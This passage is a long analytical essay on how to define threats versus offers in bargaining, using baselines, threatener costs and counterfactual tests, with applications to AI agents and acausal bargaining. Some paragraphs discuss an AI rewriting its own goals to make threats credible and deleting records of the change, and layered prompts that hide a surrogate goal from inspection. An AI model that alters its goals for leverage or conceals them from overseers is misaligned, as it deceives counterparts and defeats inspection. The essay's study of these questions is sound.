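The 2025 post with the paperclip story is the most detailed recent attempt to show that the races are harmless. It argues that nobody has to commit in a hurry, because an agent can refuse to simulate its opponents until it has settled its own policy. If both sides do that, each has to guess what the other will accept, so both have reason to aim near the middle.

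The post also proposes a way to limit the damage when the guesses overlap. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. The loss is small for small overlaps but grows quickly. Under the same rule, two agents that each demanded 60% would get 20% each, and two that each demanded two thirds would get nothing.

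*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* has a flaw that might be fatal, which its author found within days. A target could add an exception to its refusal policy and yield to any rock that bound itself without taking the exception into account. The exception seems harmless, since by definition it can't have encouraged the rocks it covers. But if all careful targets add it, an agent that blindly turns itself into a rock gets what it demands, and the commitment race resumes.

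Other researchers accept that commitments may clash and try to make the clashes less harmful. They study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave neither side worse off than it would otherwise have been. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AIs, published an agenda for this work in April 2026. DiGiovanni thinks the idea is promising but not guaranteed to work.

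### Judging by the whole population

Defenders of refusal can reply that Bob might have met threateners other than the rock, and that he should judge his policy against all of them. The earlier break-even condition then applies to a mixture of threateners. Suppose every threatener would target Bob if he were a payer, and 15% would target him even if he were a refuser. Per potential threatener, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,500 on average, so he should pay.

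But the 15% may not be fixed. A reader of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If most rocks are former exploiters who have hidden their origins, targets will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them, and the trick will stop working. Suppose half of the rocks in Bob's population would never have bound themselves if they had expected refusal. Refusing then costs him only $750 and is the better policy. If only a fifth would have held back, refusing costs $1,200 and he should still pay. Here, at least a third of the rocks must be sensitive to refusal for the argument to succeed.

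They also have to be sensitive to Bob's own refusal. A threatener that committed itself before it knew Bob existed was relying on a general idea of how targets behave. Bob's policy affects that idea only if the threatener somehow modelled agents like him, or if enough other targets decide as he does. The post's author came to think that the reader's reply might work, but found it hard to see how a simple mind could be influenced by the choice of a much more complicated one that it can't simulate. His tentative answer was that complicated minds may use simpler decision rules, which the simple mind could imagine.

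A rock loses $500 whenever it meets a refuser and gains $1,000 whenever it meets a payer, so on average it makes money as long as more than a third of its targets pay. Competition might thin out the rocks over time if they meet enough refusers, but the refusers could disappear first because they lose $10,000 in every clash, twenty times as much as the rock does.

To tell whether refusing leaves him better off, Bob would need to know how many threateners ignore his policy, how many of those would have held back if they had expected agents like him to refuse, and how much harm the rest would do. Someone studying ransomware could look for evidence in records of past attacks. Agents that bargain only by predicting one another have no such records of the whole population, so they must rely on their priors. Two such agents could accept the population argument and still clash because they disagree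 about who is in the population.

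## Defining a threat by a baseline

The calculations so far assume that Bob can recognize a threat. But Alice's plan can only leave him worse off relative to some other outcome. The usual approach is to choose such an outcome, called the baseline, and compare the results of accepting and refusing with it. Let *b* be the value of the baseline to the target, *a* the value of accepting the proposal, and *r* the value of refusing it if the proposer then follows through. The proposal is a threat if *r* is less than *b*, and an offer if *a* is greater than *b*.

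If the baseline is the $10,000 Bob had before Alice spoke, her demand is a threat because *r* is $0. Suppose she instead offers to paint his house for $1,000 and he thinks the work is worth $1,500. Then *r* is $10,000 and *a* is $10,500, so this is an offer.

A proposal can be both a threat and an offer. Alice might tell Bob that she will pay him $2,000 to paint her house, which he would gladly do for half that, and that she will press the button if he refuses. Philosophers call such proposals "throffers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion counts them as threats, because it classifies a proposal by whichever of the two outcomes the recipient likes less. An agent that refuses every threat would then have to turn down a well-paid job and lose all its money.

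The wording of a proposal doesn't determine *b*. As the entry points out, either a robber or a company selling a life-saving drug could say "your money or your life."

### Armstrong's game tree

Armstrong modeled extortion as a short game. The extorter either lets the default happen or makes a threat. The target of a threat surrenders or resists, and if the target resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong also listed conditions on the payoffs, and the payoffs for Alice and Bob meet all of them.

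| Condition | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|
| Surrender is the extorter's best outcome | Alice gets $11,000, more than she can get in any other way |
| The target prefers the default to surrendering | Bob has $10,000 by default and $9,000 if he pays |
| The extorter would rather back down, or never have threatened, than carry out the threat | Alice has $10,000 in either of those cases and $9,500 if she presses the button |
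| The target prefers the default to having the threat carried out | Bob has $10,000 by default and $0 if she presses the button |

Armstrong uses "threat" loosely enough to cover even a negotiator's hint that he will walk away. He counts a threat as extortion when it also meets the last condition, that *r* is less than *b*, which is the same test as before. If only the other three conditions held, Bob would do better to refuse even if Alice followed through.

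None of the conditions involves fairness. Armstrong points out that one can extort fair treatment, and that many civil rights movement boycotts might count as extortion, depending on the default.

Three of the four conditions refer to the default, but the tree doesn't specify it, so two people could agree on every payoff and still disagree about whether an offer is extortion. Suppose Alice has a lamp that is worth $500 to her and $1,300 to Bob. Lamps like it usually sell for $900. She tells him that he can have it for $1,000 or not at all. If the default is a sale at $900, each would gain $400 by default. Paying $1,000 raises Alice's gain to $500 and cuts Bob's to $300, and if she refuses to sell, neither gains anything. All four conditions hold, so Alice is extorting money from Bob. If the default is no sale, Bob gains $300 by accepting and loses nothing by refusing, so she has made him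 an ordinary offer.

### Three candidates

Modern philosophical work on the problem largely starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which described the baseline as the normal, natural or expected course of events. These words are ambiguous, since what we expect of someone can be what he usually does or what he ought to do. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* calls the two readings the statistical and the moral baseline. The two usually match. For example, people don't normally shoot someone for refusing to hand over money, and they ought not to.

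Nozick also gave an example in which the two baselines give different results. An owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he tells the slave that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer relative to what normally happens, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off and accepting spares him a beating. But the slave ought not to be beaten at all, so relative to what ought to happen, refusing leaves him worse off and the proposal is a threat.

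Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline. If a shopkeeper raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they normally would be, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative baseline is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, calls this the "subtraction baseline". Without the shopkeeper, the customers couldn't buy his goods at any price, so he isn't threatening them.

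This third baseline is ambiguous because "doing nothing" can mean making no proposal or leaving the recipient alone altogether. If the slave owner had made no proposal, he would have beaten the slave as usual, but if he had left the slave alone, he would not have beaten him. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, asks what the recipient could have done without the proposer's interference. In one of his cases, a destitute man on an island accepts a job that barely keeps him alive. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the job with what the man could have had on the mainland, and calls the offer coercive.

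The table below applies the three baselines to these cases and two others. In one, also from Nozick, a drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 a dose now also demands that the addict do an unpleasant task. In the other, from White's *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, a police detective refuses to look into a jewel theft unless the victim pays him $1,000.

| Proposal | What normally happens | What ought to happen | What happens if the proposer does nothing |
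|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Slave owner offers to skip a beating | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Shopkeeper raises his prices | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Supplier demands a task as well as $20 | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Detective wants $1,000 to investigate | Threat | Threat | Offer |

The shopkeeper and the supplier get the same result under all three baselines, so no rule for choosing among them can separate the two cases. Yet Nozick thought the supplier was making a threat, and hardly anyone thinks that of the shopkeeper. The difference seems to be that the customer can shop elsewhere and the addict can't. Frankfurt accordingly allowed that withholding a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the recipient in his power. For that, the recipient must badly need the benefit and have no other ready source of it, and the proposer must ask an unfair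 price. But deciding whether a price is unfair again requires moral judgement.

Nozick let the recipient's preferences decide when the normal and moral baselines conflict. The slave prefers the moral baseline, under which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the normal one, under which he gets his dose for $20, so both face threats. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should count only when the baselines conflict, and proposed letting them decide in every case. But most workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, and most customers would like free electricity, so under his proposal an employer who fires shirkers and a utility that cuts off people who don't pay would both be making threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr even accepts that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television habit, Smith coerces him by offering to give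 it up for a fee.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion defends the moral baseline, which he often understands in terms of rights. On his view, the detective is making a threat because he owes the victim an investigation. A private investigator who asks for the same $1,000 is making an offer, because he owes her nothing. But White points out that blackmail doesn't fit the general pattern, since it seems wrong to threaten to reveal a secret even when one would be entitled to reveal it. Zimmerman borrows another difficult case from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just, but Zimmerman still thinks the threat is coercive.

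Zimmerman mainly objects to having to decide whether a wage is just before deciding whether the work is coerced. Socialists and defenders of the free market have long argued over whether low-wage work is coerced, because both sides think coercion would count against it. If they must first settle whether the wage is just, knowing whether the work is coerced can't help them settle that question.

These philosophers mostly wanted to know when coercion is wrong and when it excuses its victims. Bob has the narrower aim of finding a baseline that identifies the proposals he would benefit from being known to refuse. The statistical baseline is poorly suited to this because a threatener can change what is normal. Alice could destroy $100 of Bob's money every day for a month and then propose to stop for $1,000. By then the losses would be normal, so her proposal would count as an offer. If Bob refused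 only proposals that counted as threats under this baseline, Alice would have a reason to start destroying his money.

The moral baseline closes that loophole, but it works only if Alice can predict what Bob thinks she owes him. If their moral views differ, Alice may make an offer that she considers fair but Bob treats as extortion.

### Everybody picks their own

A man passing a pond tells a mother who can't swim that he will pull her drowning son out for $1,000. He can point out that he didn't push the boy in, and that the boy would die if he weren't there. Compared with that baseline, he is offering her something worth far more than $1,000. The mother can answer that the baseline should be a free rescue, because anyone ought to save a drowning child for nothing, and that his proposal is therefore a threat to let her son die.

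*Factors of extortion scenarios* contains a possible definition of the default that avoids morality: what the proposer would have done if he were maximising only his own utility. By that standard, a man who demands money to rescue a drowning boy is making an offer if he cares only about money and dry clothes, but a threat if he couldn't have borne to watch the boy drown. The kinder man is therefore the extortionist, even though both use the same words. Baumann acknowledges that laws punishing people for failing to help in an emergency are also technically extortion under this definition, if a pure egoist would by default have walked on. Baumann thinks people accept such laws because the average person benefits from them, and adds that one could equally well call them trade.

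States argue the same way. When the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, Kennedy (1962) called this a "deliberately provocative and unjustified change in the status quo". He conceded in the same address that Americans were already used to being targets of Soviet missiles. But he appealed partly to what was normal and partly to what was right, arguing that the Soviet Union had never before stationed such weapons outside its own territory, that it had broken its assurances, and that the region had a special relationship with the United States.

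According to Armstrong, the Soviet baseline was that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. The missiles were the threat and the naval blockade a response to it relative to the American baseline, but the blockade was the threat relative to the Soviet one. Armstrong adds that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Almost nothing could then count as extortion, because hardly anything could leave either side worse off.

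The same problem arises in pay disputes. Suppose a firm has long paid its staff $50,000 and now wants to pay them $46,000. Anyone who refuses must leave for a rival that pays $44,000. The union sees a threat because it takes the firm's long-standing pay as the baseline. Management argues that the industry is in decline, so the baseline is the going rate of $44,000 and the offer is generous. If they settle on $48,000, it is unclear whether that becomes the baseline for the next round. If it does, both sides have a reason to fight over it besides this year's wages.

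In a firefighters' strike, each side can accuse the other of holding the public hostage. New Zealand's career firefighters have been in a dispute with their employer, Fire and Emergency New Zealand, since 2025. A house in Dunedin caught fire during their 52nd strike, which lasted one hour. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Fenz and union trade barbs and blame after house fire roars during weekly strike*, the employer said that the professional crew would have taken about one minute to get there and that the first volunteers took eight. It accused the union of putting the public at risk with every strike. The union replied that the risk was growing whether or not its members were on strike, because the employer could not provide enough staff or reliable fire engines, and that the employer was endangering the public by refusing to settle. SunLive's *Fire and Emergency warn 10-hour strikes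 pose risk* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the employer was warning about 10-hour strikes.

Three baselines give three descriptions of the same seven-minute delay. The employer compares the strike with an ordinary day when a crew is on duty, so the strike takes something away from the public. The union thinks the employer had already done that before the strike, because its baseline is a properly staffed and equipped service. Someone who thinks that nobody has to work without an agreed contract could use the do-nothing baseline and conclude that the firefighters are only offering their labour at a price.

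In Armstrong's hardest case, one person has all the water, another has all the food, and both will die unless they trade. If the baseline is no deal (the "disagreement point" in bargaining theory), neither can make a threat, because refusing a demand leaves the other person no worse off than the baseline, in which they die anyway. The water owner could ask for nearly all the food and still be making an offer. Yet neither would ever choose to let both of them die, so it seems odd to treat that as the default. If the baseline is instead a trade that keeps both alive, any firm demand, even for an equal split, becomes a threat, because refusing it means death. A policy of refusing threats would therefore never apply under the first baseline, but under the second it would apply to every firm demand, and two traders who both followed it would die.

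Skilled negotiators try to move the default while appearing only to describe it. For example, a general might say that he would accept the terms himself, but can't be sure of controlling his army when it arrives. He presents an attack as something that will happen anyway, so he can ask for a concession in return for helping to prevent it.

### Why should the default count at all?

In 2010 Vladimir Nesov raised a more basic objection on LessWrong. Once Alice has made her threat, Bob knows that the default, in which she says nothing, is no longer possible. Nesov asked what still makes that outcome special, and how Bob could tell extortion from trade by looking only at the payoffs he now faces.

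A second story with the same payoffs shows the difficulty. Bob's $10,000 is in a burning building. Alice, who has $9,500, can fetch it, and an insurer will pay her $500 if she does. She asks Bob for $1,000.

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice fetches the money anyway | $10,000 | $10,000 |

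These are the same payoffs as in the button threat once Alice has made it. The only difference is that without Alice, Bob would have lost everything in this story and kept everything in the button threat. If Bob may not consider what would have happened without her, he has to give Alice the same answer in both stories. But an agent that refuses threats still needs to be able to trade. Nesov remarked that without a default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, so not blowing up someone's car would count as a charitable gift.

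People who replied to Nesov pointed out that Alice would have kept quiet if she had expected Bob to refuse. Nesov asked why Bob should care about that unreal outcome and not about one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster gives him $1,000. Bob's policy could have affected whether Alice threatened him, but it couldn't have brought the monster into existence. This is a good answer for an agent that follows UDT, since its calculation includes the histories in which Alice keeps quiet.

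But the answer also changes the test. The default now matters because a policy of refusal would have made it more likely, and such a policy can also raise the chance of outcomes that have nothing to do with threats. If Alice has no other buyer for her lamp and knows that Bob never pays more than $900, she may well sell it to him for $900. So Bob can benefit from being known to refuse the $1,000 price, even if no sale is the default and her price is an ordinary offer. An agent that refused whenever it benefited from being known to refuse would be a hard bargainer in general, with no special rule about extortion.

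Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is what it feels like when the mind recommends not cooperating, after a calculation that people can't observe. If so, the label reflects the result of that calculation rather than a property of the situation. An agent told to refuse extortion would then have to decide when to refuse almost entirely by intuition. The hypothesis fits the firefighters rather well, since each side calls the other's conduct a threat just when it has decided not to give way. It is harder to reconcile with Alice's button, which looks like a threat under every baseline.

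Bob can at least remember having $10,000 before Alice turned up. Most people who bargain also share laws, customary prices and ideas about decent behaviour, which give them a default for most purposes. Armstrong thinks settling on some default matters more than finding the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it.

Agents that bargain only by predicting each other lack most of what they would need to set a baseline. Critch's two civilisations, one wanting happy animals and the other paperclips, have no history together, so there is no normal course of dealings between them. They may also disagree about what strangers owe each other. Critch hopes that many civilisations would independently arrive at similar norms, which might help, but only if those norms cover what strangers owe each other.

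The do-nothing baseline works no better for acausal bargains. Bob can ask how things stood just before Alice spoke, but an acausal bargain has no such moment. To find the default, B would have to work out what A would do if A had never thought about B, and B has known that this isn't the real situation for as long as they have been bargaining. Nesov's objection therefore applies from the start.

Both sides might settle on the same default because it stands out, as two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Schelling studied such focal points, and one reply to Nesov defined extortion as pushing someone below a focal point. Nesov answered that focal points are themselves far from having a formal definition. What stands out to a civilisation also depends on its history, which the other civilisation can only guess at.

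Suppose A plans to make 60 paperclips if B looks after some animals, and none otherwise. A has no other use for paperclips, so it takes zero as the baseline and regards the plan as an offer. B predicts the plan correctly but reasons that a civilisation like A would ordinarily make 100 paperclips for its own offices. With 100 as the baseline, the plan looks to B like a threat to withhold them. If B has a policy of refusing threats, it does nothing for the animals and gets no paperclips, even though it would have been glad to get 60.

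## Defining a threat by the threatener's purpose and costs

If A and B could recognise a threat by the purpose and costs of the agent making it, they would not have to agree on a normal number of paperclips. If Bob refuses to pay, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing. She plans to press it only because the plan might make him pay. A definition based on these two facts seems to need no baseline, because it compares only the options Alice has after Bob refuses.

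Schelling gave the classic version of this definition in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Someone makes a threat when she says she will do something she would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If she would want to do it anyway, Schelling calls it a warning. A landowner who tells a trespasser she will shoot is making a threat, but if she says she will call the police, she is giving a warning.

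Textbook game theory defines a threat by its payoffs. Alice threatens Bob if she declares that she will respond to some choice of his with an act that harms them both. Soares (2022) gives nearly the same definition of a threat "in the technical sense", which is a commitment to harm an agent in a way that also leaves oneself worse off, in an attempt to change what the agent does. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a threatener as planning a harmful act that she would otherwise have no interest in, such as spending $100 on adverts attacking someone's business.

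To make the cost condition exact, let *c* be what the threatener gets by backing down after a refusal, minus what she gets by carrying out the plan. A harmful plan meets the condition if *c* is above zero. For Alice, *c* is $10,000 minus $9,500, or $500.

A threat doesn't have to be one that would hurt the target more than the threatener. Some game theorists had thought that a plausible threat must, and Schelling disagreed, using the example of two people who both want the last slice of toast. If he threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless he gets the toast, you will hand it over if you believe he has arranged to have no choice, just as you would if he threatened to throw his scrambled eggs.

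### Warnings that a refuser should heed

In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin advises agents to refuse any threat from someone whose payoffs they don't know. A reader objected that following this rule would mean ignoring a demand to pay the mortgage or lose the house. Samin agreed that such a demand isn't a threat, because the lender is acting in its own interest.

Suppose Bob owes a bank $150,000 and stops paying. The bank sends him a letter saying it will repossess his house unless he pays. It can recover $130,000 by repossessing and selling the house, and nothing by leaving him there. Here *c* is −$130,000, so the letter is a warning. A policy of ignoring such letters would not protect Bob's house, though it might have stopped the bank from lending to him in the first place.

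The cost condition also helps with Nesov's puzzle about the burning building, in which Alice demands $1,000 to fetch Bob's money although an insurer would pay her $500 to do it. If Bob refuses, letting the money burn costs her $500 and ruins him, so her demand is a threat, as it was with the button. This seems right, because she would do better to fetch the money even if Bob paid her nothing, which gives him good reason to hold out. If there were no insurer and the fire were dangerous, she would be better off staying outside unless Bob paid her, and her price would be an ordinary offer. Bob can therefore refuse in both of Nesov's stories and still accept ordinary offers.

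But the condition also covers a lot of ordinary bargaining. Suppose Alice's lamp is worth $500 to her, and she offers it to Bob for $1,000, take it or leave it. If Bob turns that down but would pay $900, refusing to sell costs her $400, so her ultimatum is a threat unless she has another buyer. A company that tells its supplier to cut prices by 5% or lose its business is making a threat unless it has found a cheaper supplier, in which case it is giving a warning. Most strikes are also threats, because the strikers give up pay to change their employer's mind.

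Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, defines a threat as a move meant to get another player to accept that the game has changed, so that his favourite option now risks retaliation. For example, Biggs is about to take the last slice of pizza, which is worth 5 points to him. Wedge, who also wants it, threatens to punch him if he does, which would leave him at −10. If a bystander, Luke, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, that is a warning that only informs Biggs about the game, because Luke has no power to change it.

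This also gives the right answer about the mortgage. Repossession was in the contract from the start, so the bank is reminding Bob of a game he agreed to play. But Schiller's account depends on what the players had accepted beforehand. If everyone knows that whoever takes the last slice gets punched, Wedge isn't making a threat when she mentions it. The account uses the game as it stood before she spoke as a kind of baseline, and agents that never meet have no such moment before a threat is made.

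### When carrying out the threat pays

Suppose Alice enjoys ruining people, and ruining Bob would be worth $600 to her. Pressing the button now leaves her $100 better off, so her demand counts as a warning. She would press the button whatever Bob's policy was, so refusing can't protect him, and he should pay if he trusts her to leave the button alone afterwards. But under this definition, Bob pays Alice because she wants to hurt him, when he would otherwise refuse. Schiller doesn't require the threat to be costly, and treats a sadist as a threatener whom people have reason to believe.

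The rule also rewards people who convincingly pretend that they would rather do harm than walk away. Suppose bandits demand half of a village's wheat. If they would rather kill the farmers and take all of it than leave with nothing, their demand is a warning, and the farmers should hand over the wheat. Bandits who are unwilling to fight will therefore pretend to be willing. The farmers then have to judge each time whether the bandits are bluffing, which a policy of refusal was supposed to make unnecessary.

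Alice can also make pressing the better option for herself. If she deposits $600 that she will lose by backing down, which is one of the ways Ellsberg lists to become believable, she ends up with $9,400 if she backs down and $9,500 if she presses. Schelling noticed that someone who commits herself before she sends her message has already changed her incentives, so the message is in effect a warning.

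Having other targets can also give her a reason to carry out a threat. Once she has ruined Bob, the other nineteen are more likely to pay. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a forum question, raises such cases against Yudkowsky's claim that nobody has a reason to carry out a costly threat against a target that never responds to threats. However, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann expects that carrying out threats damages a threatener's reputation more often than not.

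| Case | Alice carries out the plan | Alice backs down | *c* | Under the cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original button | $9,500 | $10,000 | $500 | Threat |
| She enjoys ruining Bob | $10,100 | $10,000 | −$100 | Warning |
| She has deposited $600 | $9,500 | $9,400 | −$100 | Warning |
| She has nineteen other targets | $10,070 | $10,000 | −$70 | Warning |

A careful target believes a threat only if the threatener will want to carry it out or will have no choice. A definition that requires the threatened act to be costly to the threatener at the moment of acting therefore covers mainly threats that nobody should believe.

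Asking where the gain comes from fixes part of this problem. The $570 Alice expects from her other targets would come from frightening them, and she made the deposit only to frighten Bob. In both cases she still aims to change someone's choice, so one should measure her costs as they were before she made any such arrangement.

An AI that can edit its own goals might make the arrangement hard to find. It could give itself a desire to ruin anyone who refuses it, and then truthfully tell Bob that it would enjoy ruining him. Soares expects that if an AI gave in to agents like this, others would "lobotomize themselves" to exploit it and would hide the evidence.

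### Tracing the purpose back

Samin's answer to the mortgage question already offers a way to fix the definition. An agent that acts in its own interest isn't making a threat if nobody shaped it to have that interest in order to influence the target. A tenant should pay rent to a landlord who would evict her to let the flat to someone else, as long as she is sure he didn't alter himself to appear to have that motive. The AI that edited its goals fails this test, because it chose its new desire for the effect on people like Bob.

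The repaired definition has to cover agents that never altered themselves. Schelling describes threateners who give the power to punish to sadists, or to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people more reason to delegate to AI agents. An AI built for this purpose could sincerely want to carry out its threats without knowing why it wants to. To tell whether it is making a threat, Bob would have to ignore what it wants and ask why someone built it.

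Vengeful people are harder to classify. In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013) report that the desire for revenge plays a part in 10% to 20% of homicides worldwide. They argue that humans evolved this desire because retaliation deterred others from exploiting the avenger. People enjoy revenge, but McCullough and colleagues think the enjoyment itself needs explaining. So if Alice would press the button out of sheer spite, she has that spite because it changed how people treated her ancestors, though this came about through natural selection and not anyone's intention.

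If the tracing stops at the last agent that had a purpose, her spite counts the same as a boulder that nobody pushed, and Bob should give in. That leaves a loophole, because a firm could train thousands of bargaining AIs, keep the ones that earn the most, and end up with vindictive ones that nobody set out to make.

Bob could close the loophole by counting every process that favoured a disposition because targets gave in to it. But it is then hard to say which processes to leave out. Legislators let banks repossess houses partly so that borrowers will repay, which makes even the mortgage letter look a little like a threat. One can answer that selling the house would repay the bank even if no borrower changed his behaviour. That answer doesn't work for a late fee that costs more to collect than it brings in.

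A more practical stopping point is where the target's policy could no longer have made a difference. Human spite evolved long before there were any AIs, so an AI's refusal to give in to it could not have prevented it from evolving. But this rule largely replaces the threatener's purpose with a test of how the threatener would have turned out if it had expected a different kind of target. It also leaves out later imitators. Soares suspects that an AI might do better to refuse even creatures whose vindictiveness really is inherited, because others may be watching to see whether that excuse works.

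### Deterrence

Bob can use his second button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and some of his own, to deter her from ruining him. Suppose he vows to press it if she does. He is then planning to harm her at his own expense, and only to influence what she does. His vow is a threat by the textbook definition, so if Alice has a policy of refusing threats, she should ignore it.

Schelling discusses extortion, deterrence and criminal law together because all of them can involve threats that would be costly to carry out. He quotes a history of India on the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who carried bullion through country where even a strong escort could not have protected it. A bard who met robbers would threaten to kill himself unless they left him alone. Fear of being responsible for his death usually stopped them, but robbers with a firm policy of refusing threats would have taken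 the bullion.

*Credible commitments* distinguishes threats that deter from threats that compel by their timing, by who takes the initiative and by how much monitoring they need. During the Cold War, the United States could declare that it would answer an attack on Western Europe with all its forces, including nuclear weapons, and then wait, with no deadline and no need to act unless the Soviet Union did. These criteria leave out the threat's purpose and what it would cost to carry out, so the definition treats deterrence and extortion alike.

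Even a policy of refusing counts as a threat under this definition. Once Alice has committed to pressing the button, Bob's refusal leaves him $9,000 worse off than paying would, and her $1,500 worse off. He has the policy only because it might discourage her from making that commitment.

Samin accepts part of this conclusion. A society can lock up a criminal in its own interest, to prevent further crimes, but Samin thinks punishment meant purely as a deterrent would not work on smarter people. A reader replied that a state gains by making an example of offenders, so a smart person should still take the threat seriously. That gain comes from frightening other people, so the punishment is still a threat by the purpose test, and someone who ignores it on principle may well go to prison.

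Most people would say that Bob is protecting his own money, while Alice is trying to get money she has no right to. They probably care about this distinction, but it depends on who is entitled to the $10,000, so it reintroduces the moral baseline.

### Reading a purpose from a model

It can be hard to tell what someone's purpose is even in conversation, where you can ask them. In one of Schiller's examples, four friends vote to see *Moonlight*, and the one who wanted *La La Land* announces that he is going home. He may be trying to change their minds, or he may have remembered that he left the oven on.

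An agent that knows another only through a model has to use that model to work out whether a demand is a threat. If the model only predicts behaviour, it shows only the other agent's policy. A natural sadist, an agent that made itself cruel and an agent bound by a timer could all have the same policy towards Bob, so he could predict each of them perfectly and still not know which demands were threats.

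Access to the other agent's code would help him more, because he might find its goals there. But the code may not record how the agent came to have those goals, and an agent that had changed its goals to gain leverage would have good reason to delete any such record. Even the current goals can be hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues study surrogate goals, which an owner gives to an AI agent to draw threats away from what the owner cares about. The agent might learn to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds her spending $100 on hostile adverts. She can then threaten to burn the money, and if the agent refuses and she burns it, the owner loses nothing.

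One method of giving a language model a surrogate goal uses three separate prompts. In the first, the model detects a threat to burn money. In the second, it rewrites this as a threat to run adverts, and in the third, it decides how to respond. The third prompt need not mention surrogate goals, so someone who studied only that step would find no sign that the agent cared about burning money.

Surrogate goals protect the owner only if Alice is convinced that the agent really has them. As *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* points out, a threatener may mistake a real change of goals for a ruse, or believe in a change that never happened. A target trying to tell a natural sadist from an artificial one can make the same mistakes.

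Suppose B predicts that A will melt down a stock of paperclips unless B looks after some animals, and that A would enjoy the melting. B needs to know whether A acquired this taste before or after it began to think about civilisations that like paperclips. To find out, B has to model A's history as well as its mind, and perhaps the history of whoever made A. If B knows too little, it must rely on its priors about how such tastes usually arise, but A may have chosen this taste because it would look innocent.

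## Defining a threat by what would happen otherwise

B could leave A's motives alone and ask what A would have done with its paperclips if it had nothing to gain from B. If A would have melted them anyway, its plan is a warning, and if A would have kept them, it is a threat. Bob can ask the same about Alice, who would surely have saved her $500 and left him in peace. But "nothing to gain" is vague, and people who discuss extortion often run together four more exact questions:

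- Missing target: would Alice do the harmful act if Bob did not exist?
- Unresponsive target: would she do it if Bob could not respond to incentives?
- No threat possible: would she do it if she had no way of making a threat?
- Known refuser: is Bob better off if everyone knows that he never yields to demands like hers?

Alice is making a threat if the answer to a test's question is "no", except in the known-refuser test, where the answer must be "yes". All four tests count her demand as a threat, which is probably why people treat them as interchangeable.

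Two new cases help to separate them. Nina has always done the cleaning in the flat she shares with Omar, because dirt starts to bother her slightly before it bothers him. One day she tells him she will stop unless he does half. In the other, Alice is selling a lamp that is worth $500 to her and $1,300 to Bob, her only possible buyer. A sale would create $800 of gains, and she insists on 90% of them, which means a price of $1,220.

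| Proposal | Missing target | Unresponsive target | No threat possible | Known refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Bank will repossess Bob's house unless he pays | Threat | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Kind man wants $1,000 to save a drowning boy | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Indifferent man wants the same | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer |
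| Nina will stop cleaning unless Omar helps | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Alice insists on 90% of the gains | Offer | Unclear | Unclear | Threat |

The missing-target test works well for noisy neighbours. A man who loves loud music would play it even if nobody lived next door, so he is making an offer when he asks for $10 to turn it down. If he plays it only to get paid for turning it down, he is making a threat. But the test wrongly counts the bank's warning as a threat, because without Bob there would be no loan and no house to repossess. It also fails for an Alice who enjoys ruining people. She can't ruin someone who doesn't exist, so the test counts her demand as a threat, even though she would press the button on a real Bob whatever he did.

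Nina's ultimatum counts as a threat under every test if she would otherwise have gone on cleaning, though many people would still think she is right to make it. If she would rather live in a dirty flat than keep cleaning up after Omar, she is only warning him.

### A target that cannot respond

The unresponsive-target test comes from a reply to Nesov's 2010 post. The reply defined the default as what the other player would do if they did not see you as an agent that responds to incentives. Another reader objected that this doesn't describe any particular agent, since even an agent that ignores incentives has to behave somehow.

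In the button case, how Bob responds doesn't matter, because Alice gains nothing by pressing whether he refuses everyone, pays everyone or tosses a coin.

In the lamp example, whether Alice's price of $1,220 is a threat depends on what the unresponsive Bob would do. If he never buys lamps, Alice keeps hers, so her price leaves the real Bob no worse off. If he always offers exactly $900, she sells at $900, and compared with that, her ultimatum is a threat. If he pays any price up to $1,300, she could have asked for $1,299, so $1,220 looks generous. Choosing among these Bobs requires knowing how he behaves by default, which is what the test was supposed to define.

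A reader of Armstrong's post suggested changing Alice's beliefs instead, so that the default is what she would do if she didn't think extortion or trade was possible. This only requires imagining that Alice is mistaken, without also imagining a peculiar Bob. Armstrong liked the definition but expected that it would be hard to work out honestly what she would have done.

### Contrived threats

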